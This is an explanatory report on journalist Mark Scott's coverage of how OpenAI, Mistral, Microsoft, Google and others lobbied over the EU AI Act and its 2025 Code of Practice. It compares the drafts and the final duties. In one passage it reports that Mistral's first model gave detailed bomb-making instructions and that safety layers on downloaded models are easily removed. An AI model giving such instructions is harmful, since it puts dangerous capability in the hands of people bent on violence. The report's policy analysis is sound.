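# Mark Scott on industry lobbying over EU AI rules

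## Who is Mark Scott, and which rules were companies trying to change?

Mark Scott is a journalist and policy analyst who writes about how governments regulate technology. He was chief technology correspondent at the political news outlet POLITICO until 2024 and now publishes the newsletter Digital Politics. One of the laws he follows is the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. US technology groups, AI labs such as OpenAI, and European startups such as the French model developer Mistral AI all lobbied over it, first while Parliament and governments were negotiating the text and later over how and when it would apply.

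### Scott's career and writings

Scott spent almost a decade at the New York Times, where he was European technology correspondent, according to Brown University's *Mark Scott*. He also reported for Bloomberg Businessweek on green technology, macroeconomics and European politics. At POLITICO he led the technology coverage and wrote the newsletter Digital Bridge. As a visiting fellow at Brown, he had more than a year to study how the EU's social media rules should apply to the large platforms, and he has continued to focus on social media at least as much as on AI.

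Scott joined the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 September 2024, according to *Atlantic Council names Mark Scott as Senior Resident Fellow*, an announcement by its research arm, DFRLab. He still appears to hold that post. The Atlantic Council's staff page, *Mark Scott*, listed him as senior resident fellow in August 2026, and DFRLab lists a paper of his from April 2026 on the EU's framework for AI and health data. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, made him a part-time contributing editor in February 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor*). He still had a tie to the outlet in June 2026, when he was due to speak at an event it helped to organise, but it is less certain that he is still a contributing editor.

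Digital Politics has a free monthly edition and at least one edition a week for paying subscribers. By June 2026, Scott had written 100 editions in 22 months, totaling just under 260,000 words by his count in *Digital Politics at 100* (2026). He told readers he started Digital Politics to understand what was going on around him, and he admitted to a bias toward Western policymaking because he spends much of his time on Brussels, London and Washington.

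This account of Scott's views draws on his newsletter, interviews and social media posts, but not on his POLITICO articles. He was at POLITICO in 2023, when negotiators settled the most disputed parts of the AI Act, so he may have written about events that year that his later work doesn't mention. His social media posts also give little detail. In December 2024, for instance, he predicted on the social network Bluesky that in the coming year "AI lobbying will finally start to pay off", but he didn't name a company or a law in the post.

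Scott also has a business connection with one of the companies he covers. In *Europe's 'Jekyll and Hyde' tech strategy* (2025), his free November edition, he announced that he had partnered with Microsoft and the polling company YouGov for a dinner in Brussels on 10 December. The dinner was to review the year's digital policymaking and include YouGov's findings on Europeans' attitudes toward technology. He announced the partnership at the top of the edition but did not state its terms. Further down, he published a chart of the technology industry's biggest spenders on lobbying in Brussels. In January 2026, he listed exclusive YouGov polling among the contents of his December editions.

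### What the AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act sorts AI systems by use. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

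The next category is high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI that serves as a safety part of a product such as a surgical robot. Companies may sell these systems only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed these requirements until December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

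Below that level, the law mostly requires transparency. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The remaining systems, the great majority, face few or no new requirements.

A scheme of this kind is hard to apply to a model with many different uses. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU institutions were still considering the proposal. After a dispute in 2023 over what negotiators then called foundation models, the final law set separate duties for these models under the name "general-purpose AI models".

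The Commission uses a rough test to decide which models count. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) to train it and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the computation that goes into a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Every provider of such a model has four basic duties, which the Commission lists in the European Commission's *General FAQ*:

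- keep technical documentation and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the training summary. Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly outside these rules. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used for the original, and even then they need to document only their own changes.

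A second, heavier set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. A provider whose model reaches the threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider may argue that the model is still not among the most capable, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

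Providers in this group must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt. The threshold matters to developers because a company whose model is just over it has to show a regulator that the model is safe enough, whereas the work just below it is largely documentation and disclosure. The threshold may change, since it is under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

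The duties are broad, so the Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. The code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it. A provider can follow it or show by other means that it meets the duties, and the Commission then judges whether those other means are adequate.

Several bodies enforce the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also enforces the bans and transparency rules when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

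Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

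The Commission intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The unit that evaluates models is also small, with a staff of 36 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to press reporting that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

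### How an EU law passes, and where lobbyists act

The Commission drafts and proposes a law. It then needs approval from the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Each can amend the proposal, but both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. The procedure allows up to three rounds, called readings, but more than 85% of laws pass at the first, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*.

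Lobbying can start before there is a proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes how corporate lobbyists sit in expert groups that help the Commission prepare legislation, and how they contribute to its strategies for whole industries. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it judges these practices as an opponent, but its account of where lobbyists gain access is useful. A company that persuades officials at this stage has an advantage, because everyone else must then argue for changing the draft.

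In Parliament the proposal goes to a committee, which appoints one MEP as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, while "shadow" rapporteurs follow the work for the other political groups. These roles make it fairly easy for lobbyists to decide whom to approach. According to Pulse-Z, an online outlet, interest groups target the rapporteur, the shadows and the leading committee members, supply them with analyses and invite them to conferences and seminars.

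The Council is harder to follow from outside. Civil servants from the member states go through the text in working parties, and lobbyists approach them through the permanent representations, which are in effect the governments' embassies to the EU. Lobbyists can also try to persuade a minister in a national capital, who then instructs the officials in Brussels. This may well be the most direct route for a company that its home government considers important to the national economy.

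Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to work out a common text. According to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the institutions developed such informal contacts to speed up a procedure that critics found slow and prone to gridlock. Lobbyists cannot attend, but they can send wording to the negotiators or persuade a government to hold out against a particular clause. The 2023 dispute over foundation models came to a head at this stage.

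Companies can keep lobbying after a law is adopted. The AI Act left much of the detail to later documents, including the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission consulted companies, among others, on those guidelines in April and May 2025. Companies can also press for an amendment to the law itself. An amendment such as the Digital Omnibus on AI has to go through the whole legislative procedure again, which gives lobbyists the same chances to influence it.

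Outsiders can trace some of this lobbying much more easily than the rest. MEPs and their assistants must publish their meetings, and they had published about 67,000 in the current term by July 2026, according to Transparency International EU (2026), an anti-corruption group. At the Council, the EU's register of lobbyists covers only the general secretariat, not the national officials who negotiate. Scott wrote in his November 2025 edition that lobbying in Brussels had never reached the scale of lobbying in Washington, partly because the EU does less to make companies disclose what they spend. But weak disclosure would better explain why recorded spending is low than why actual spending is low, so any figure for lobbying in Brussels may be too low.

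### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

The dates when the AI Act came into force and its provisions began to apply are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: The Council agrees its negotiating position.
- June 2023: Parliament adopts its own position.
- December 2023: Negotiators reach a political agreement in trilogue.
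- June 2024: Parliament and Council complete the adoption of the law, the date given in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: The first eight bans begin to apply.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice, according to techUK's *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025).
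- 2 August 2025: The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).
- May 2026: Parliament and Council reach a political agreement on the omnibus, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
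- 29 June 2026: The Council gives the omnibus its final approval, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026).
- 27 July 2026: The omnibus enters into force, three days after publication.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models begin.

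## How did companies lobby over foundation models, and what did they gain?

*A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Scott from early June 2023, ten days before Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. It covered a summit in northern Sweden where US and EU officials had talked about a voluntary code for generative AI. Scott called the White House's approach to AI "very industry-led". He also saw a commercial interest behind both sides' positions. He said the companies that had invested most in AI were American, and Europeans, who had few such companies, saw another field that Americans could dominate. He considered it a problem that until very recently the AI Act "didn't even look at generative AI", though he added that the EU was trying to fix this.

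Scott did not discuss lobbying in Brussels in the interview, and his remark about the White House is not a claim about the Commission. He even rejected the European belief that US policymakers are all in the pockets of Meta and Amazon. He thought Europe's habit of regulating first was not driven by any real commercial need, mostly because Europe had so few technology companies. That view was soon out of date, as by November France and Germany were resisting Parliament's rules, arguing that they would hurt European AI startups.

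### OpenAI's private requests

OpenAI started lobbying in Brussels before it released ChatGPT. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, according to records that Perrigo obtained for TIME through freedom of information requests (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). OpenAI's staff were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the staff did not explain what good regulation would look like.

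OpenAI made more specific requests in a seven-page white paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. It argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked for exceptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. Finally, it wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

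Parliament's June 2023 text did not include the amendment but added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for global regulation and had asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful systems. A company can want that and still object to treating GPT-3 as high-risk. Leufer's complaint was narrower and harder to answer. He said OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but resisted making those measures a legal minimum.

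### Meetings and position papers in 2023

By March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators had proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Lobbying of MEPs peaked that month, with 67 reported meetings on AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The American Chamber of Commerce held seven of those meetings, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI held four each.

The companies' leaders then came in person. Altman toured European capitals in May and said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but soon withdrew the warning. Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), and announced a voluntary "AI Pact" with one of them, Thierry Breton. Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month later.

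MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October. Two-thirds of these (185) were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56% from 2019 to 2022. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

The campaigners took the figures for MEPs from Parliament's published records, collected by the monitoring project Parltrack. They counted a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, so they would have missed AI discussions listed under vaguer titles and any meeting an MEP did not report. The data also stop a month before the dispute over foundation models peaked, and they do not cover national ministries, where the European startups were most active. Corporate Europe Observatory later put industry's share of the Commission meetings in 2023 at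 78%, compared with 87% in the earlier figures. Industry had far more access by either figure, but a count of meetings cannot show who persuaded whom.

During the trilogues, Google, Microsoft and Meta sent national governments position papers with detailed rewordings of the draft rules. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers from the Swedish government. Meta's ran to 134 pages and copied the layout of the negotiators' working document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the agreed text. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. All three companies opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

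Microsoft and Google disagreed about the stricter tier that negotiators were considering for "very capable" models in October 2023. Microsoft proposed in a paper dated 13 October that the law should cover only the most capable models. The press reported the tiered approach four days later, which suggests that someone had told Microsoft about the closed talks. Google wanted negotiators to reject the stricter tier.

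### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Mistral was only a few months old and had about 20 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founding adviser who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. As a minister that year, he had said "we need more regulation". He later helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against Parliament's text, and wrote that the text's rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models.

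According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. He nevertheless sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and reportedly made €23 million from his Mistral shares.

In Germany, the model developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder also attended a cabinet retreat. The German companies SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and Fortune (2023) attributed the French and German governments' position more to support for such domestic companies than to any wish to please US technology groups.

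In November the French and German governments asked for the planned approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives ended a trilogue meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as they left the meeting he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10% at most.

France and Germany then set out their alternative with Italy in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The only compulsory element for foundation models would be a "model card" describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of safety tests. Developers would otherwise follow codes of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first, and a penalty system could follow only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed two tiers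 of models.

### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

Mensch argued against imposing duties on models. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", he wrote in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He gave the example of the programming language C, which people can use to write malware, and noted that governments ban the malware but not the language.

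The argument is stronger than the analogy. A model that summarises recipes can also rank job applicants, and a regulator who sees only the model cannot tell how much harm a mistake would do. The AI Act already put duties on the maker of the hiring tool. That company would have to show that its product worked, so it would want a supplier with good test results. Model developers would then be under pressure to produce those results, even without duties of their own. Separate duties on models would mostly add paperwork, which is harder for a company of 20 people to handle than for Google. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* makes a similar point about independent researchers who share modified models and have no compliance department.

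But developers make some safety decisions before anyone builds a product with their model. The startup news site Sifted reported that Mistral's first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, while models from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake". Rules for medical devices or hiring tools would not help here, because someone who wants to build a bomb does not need a regulated product and will not register as the provider of one.

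Downstream companies have a different problem. A small firm that pays for access to a model cannot inspect the training data for bias or retrain the model, and may not even know what the developer tested. If the law puts every duty on that firm, it must answer for faults that only the developer can find and fix.

A December 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, pointed out that users who download a model can easily remove its safety layers, sometimes by accident. It proposed banning fully open release above a certain capability level, and suggested 10^23 training operations as the threshold. The Commission now uses the same figure to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, so the ban would have applied to most of the open models that the law covers.

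Mensch's argument works quite well for ordinary commercial uses but poorly for deliberate misuse. It also doesn't justify letting a developer withhold information that its customers need.

### What negotiators dropped and what they kept

The European Parliament had put its duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b, which applied to all of them. The final duties are in *Article 53* (European Commission), which covers all general-purpose models, and *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute), which covers those with systemic risk.

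| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Safety test results on the model card | Only models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | Suggested for risk work and evaluation | None; a public body could check model cards | No duty on providers to use them |
| Checking training data for bias | All models | Results of bias studies on the model card | No separate duty |
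| Copyright and training data | Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative AI only | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and summary of all training content, for all models |
| Documentation | All models | Model card | All models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Codes of conduct | Only models with systemic risk |
| Reducing energy use | All models, once standards exist | Not mentioned | No design duty |
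| Quality management and public registration | All models | Not mentioned | Neither |
| Reporting serious incidents | No separate duty | Not mentioned | Only models with systemic risk |

The largest change is in the first row. Parliament wanted every developer to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and reduce them before release. The final law requires this only of the most capable models, and only for risks large enough to count as systemic. Parliament also wanted to require developers of generative AI to build in safeguards against illegal content, but neither final article requires this.

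Google, Microsoft and Meta all asked negotiators to remove the copyright disclosure duty, but they ended up with a broader one that covers open-source models too. Its wording is loose, though lobbying may not be the reason. In *AI Act in progress*, Sickinghe reports Zenner's recollection that Parliament and Council had no time to discuss the training-data summary in depth.

The three governments lost on the structure of the law. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, already had two tiers and the threshold of 10^25 training operations, and both survived in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The duties are binding, and the Commission can now impose fines. But the governments' preferred tools were also included. Codes of practice became a way to show compliance, and a footnote in the December draft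 recommended mentioning model cards. The draft also required developers of the most capable models who did not follow a code to get the Commission's approval for their alternative, whereas the final law requires only the Commission's assessment.

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. But because the threshold is fixed, it covers more models as developers use more computation.

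### Did lobbying produce these changes?

Several companies got things that they had asked for. General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, as OpenAI wanted. Microsoft had asked for the references to independent experts to go, and developers have no duty to use them. In October, negotiators had still been considering regular checks by outside auditors for the most capable models, and these were gone from the draft of 6 December. (Independent experts have since returned in another role: under rules in force since August 2026, described in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can appoint them when it evaluates a model.)

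This evidence does not prove that the companies' requests caused the result. In March 2023, Microsoft told the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Eight months later, the three governments described the law as a way of regulating "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The wording is strikingly similar, but the Commission had already built its 2021 proposal on the same principle. The Council of the EU had also started from that principle. According to its own comparison, it had chosen to regulate general-purpose *systems* that might have high-risk uses, whereas Parliament set duties that applied to models before anyone built them into a system.

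French and German industrial policy could explain much of the rest. Both governments wanted companies that could compete with US developers, and they might have resisted Parliament's text even without lobbying from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Some MEPs also had doubts. Voss said the March proposal would classify as high-risk many activities "that are not risky at all".

Still, industrial policy and lobbying are hard to separate, because ministers learn which rules will hurt companies from the companies themselves. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron and Mistral. He wrote afterwards that for the first time he could say something one week and see the head of state announce it the next. LobbyControl, a German campaign group, obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German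 government took that position. Aleph Alpha's founder later credited "a lot of work" for late improvements, although as chief executive he had some reason to exaggerate what his lobbying achieved.

This is fairly good evidence that the startups influenced their own governments, or at least strengthened a view that ministers already held. There is much weaker evidence that any company secured a particular clause of the final law. Academic work does not settle the matter. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite Cédric O's move to Mistral as an example of the revolving door between government and industry, but they say their study does not measure how far regulatory capture occurs.

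### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, about two months after the political agreement and before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Critics objected because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's chance of independence from US technology companies, and France had defended it on that basis.

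They also suspected that the talks with Microsoft had begun while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi raised the question, and reported that many people involved in the law had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

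If the talks started early, ministers weighing Mistral's arguments would have wanted to know about them. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which recounts the affair in detail, offers no document showing that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reason to oppose the duties, which would have applied to its models. The sum was also modest for a company that had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. US companies could benefit from Mistral's campaign without having arranged it. Mensch himself told Le Monde that the final AI Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

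## Did lobbying weaken the codes of practice?

EU officials have worked on two voluntary codes for AI developers with similar names. In 2023, they discussed a proposed transatlantic code of conduct with the US government. The Code of Practice of July 2025 shows companies how to meet their legal duties under the AI Act, so companies had much more reason to lobby over it. Scott has talked about the transatlantic code in some detail, but he doesn't seem to have discussed the Code of Practice in his freely available writing.

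### The transatlantic code of conduct

Scott told Hendrix in June 2023 that the Commission wrote the draft itself and that it was only a two-page briefing note. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, gave it to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, over lunch at the summit in northern Sweden. Scott heard this from Vestager. The two sides wanted to present a finished code to the G7 in the autumn, which left them less than six months.

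Scott called the plan for a code "a wonderful headline" with no detail behind it, and thought the EU and the US would struggle to agree on anything "beyond platitudes". The EU was writing a binding law, while Congress was unlikely to pass one. He attributed the sudden interest in a code to public alarm about ChatGPT, which made officials want to act, or at least appear to.

Before that, the two sides had been working on shared technical measures for trustworthy AI, and Scott said this was "kind of what industry wants". He did not say that companies had asked for the code or helped draft it.

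The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven points include testing models and reporting their limits, but no authority can enforce the code. No separate EU-US code seems to have followed.

### How the Code of Practice works

Thirteen independent experts drafted the AI Act's Code of Practice in four working groups, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). The experts started in September 2024 and wrote three drafts before the final text.

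The final code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, they should respect the signals websites use to turn away crawlers, avoid getting around paywalls, and give rights holders a way to complain. These two chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. These providers must write down how they will assess risks and what level they will accept, then apply this to each model.

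A company that signs the code of practice can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) points out that proving compliance by other means takes a lot of effort.

But the Commission also needed the companies to sign, because a voluntary code is not much use if no large developer does. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials treated the big companies' signatures as the measure of success, which made refusing to sign a useful threat. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a civil society participant as saying that officials would not give the companies everything, "but enough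 to get them to sign". The threat was weaker than it looked, since the Commission could have made the code generally valid without any signatures.

Scott's published work from this period does not address whether lobbying weakened the codes. Scott (2025), in *The European Union's New Take on Tech*, mentioned the AI Act only in passing, although the experts were finishing the code at the time. He did not discuss the code in his free newsletter of November 2025 or in *Tech policy is now industrial policy* (2026), though he may have covered it for paying subscribers.

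### What changed between the drafts

The biggest argument was about which risks a provider must look for. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the drafting with LobbyControl, the second draft separated compulsory "systemic risks" from additional risks that providers could choose to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft sent papers to national governments using the same wording to ask for it to become optional. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. A provider then had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

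Several of the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives their number as seven, while the campaigners count eight current and former members.

The final code lists four risks that every provider in the systemic-risk group must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but providers must also search for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights and society as a whole when they do. These requirements are weaker than the second draft's but somewhat stronger than the third's. A provider now has to consider discrimination, though it can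 still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

The rule on datasets that a developer gets from someone else became weaker at every step. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on these datasets. Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code has no such measure. Its rules on lawful access apply to data that a company collects by crawling the web.

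This leaves a gap, because developers also train on datasets that other people have compiled. Corporate Europe Observatory gives the example of LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train Llama 3. Copyright law still applies to such datasets, but a company can follow the code without checking them.

The campaigners also criticised the third draft for replacing a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The experts took back at least part of that concession in the final code, which came out after the campaigners' report. Signatories must build in appropriate technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users in the documentation.

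Companies also resisted testing by outsiders, according to a participant from a nonprofit who spoke to the campaigners. The final code requires independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Even with those exceptions, signatories accept more than the AI Act requires.

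### Did the companies cause the changes?

The evidence that lobbying weakened the codes is strongest on discrimination. Two companies made identically worded requests, and the next draft included the change they wanted. That is closer to proof than anything in the record of the 2023 negotiations, though the experts may have had their own reasons for the change. How much a model discriminates depends a lot on what people use it for, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover uses such as hiring.

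People on both sides later said the text had moved towards the companies. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said the final version was not perfect because "pressure from large developers has been felt", according to ANSA (2025). Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began". Google had an interest in praising a text it was about to sign, but it is unlikely to have written this if the code had become stricter.

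The US government was also pressing the EU to ease its rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker third draft. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the code too burdensome and asking for a pause in applying the AI Act.

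The letter can't explain the changes on discrimination and copyright in the third draft, because that draft had appeared the month before. The letter may have helped to delay the code, though. The final text was due in May but came out in July, and *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from US companies and the Trump administration.

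In *Postcard from Brussels*, Scott wrote in early 2026 that American attacks had played a role in the EU's softer enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. He thought the main cause was that centre-right politicians who doubted the need for the rules now held a majority in the EU institutions. The same politicians were in office while the experts drafted the Code of Practice, so his explanation might also apply to the Code, but he hasn't made that argument.

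### Who could talk to the drafters?

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, making up only about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had admitted.

But the developers had separate workshops with the working group chairs, which nobody else could attend. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also on the list.

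The other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they had to send in questions beforehand and vote for their favourites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

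Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works at the nonprofit The Future Society, say that the imbalance grew towards the end. They wrote in June 2025 that a few leading US companies were having bilateral meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text. LexisNexis' *EU to finalise GPAI Code of Practice July 2025* (2025) also reported that bilateral talks were continuing. The claim about exclusive access to the text rests on Nemitz and Oueslati's word, because they did not say how they knew.

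Officials have good reasons to consult developers more closely than others on some points. Developers know which tests work on their models and how long those tests take, and outsiders may write requirements that nobody can meet. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the law did not require officials to include civil society at all.

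This justifies technical workshops, but it doesn't explain why nobody else got the minutes. Discrimination and copyright also differ from the technical questions, because developers can explain what a check would cost them, but other people would bear the harm.

### Was the final code still too strict?

The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the final code still "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It also argued that signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign. Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025) reports that the Business Software Alliance saw "welcome improvements" but wanted more time to comply. Mistral called the rules "manageable", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*.

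CCIA's argument that signatories are at a disadvantage is not very convincing, because companies outside the code have the same legal duties. Amazon and Google signed the code within about three weeks of its publication.

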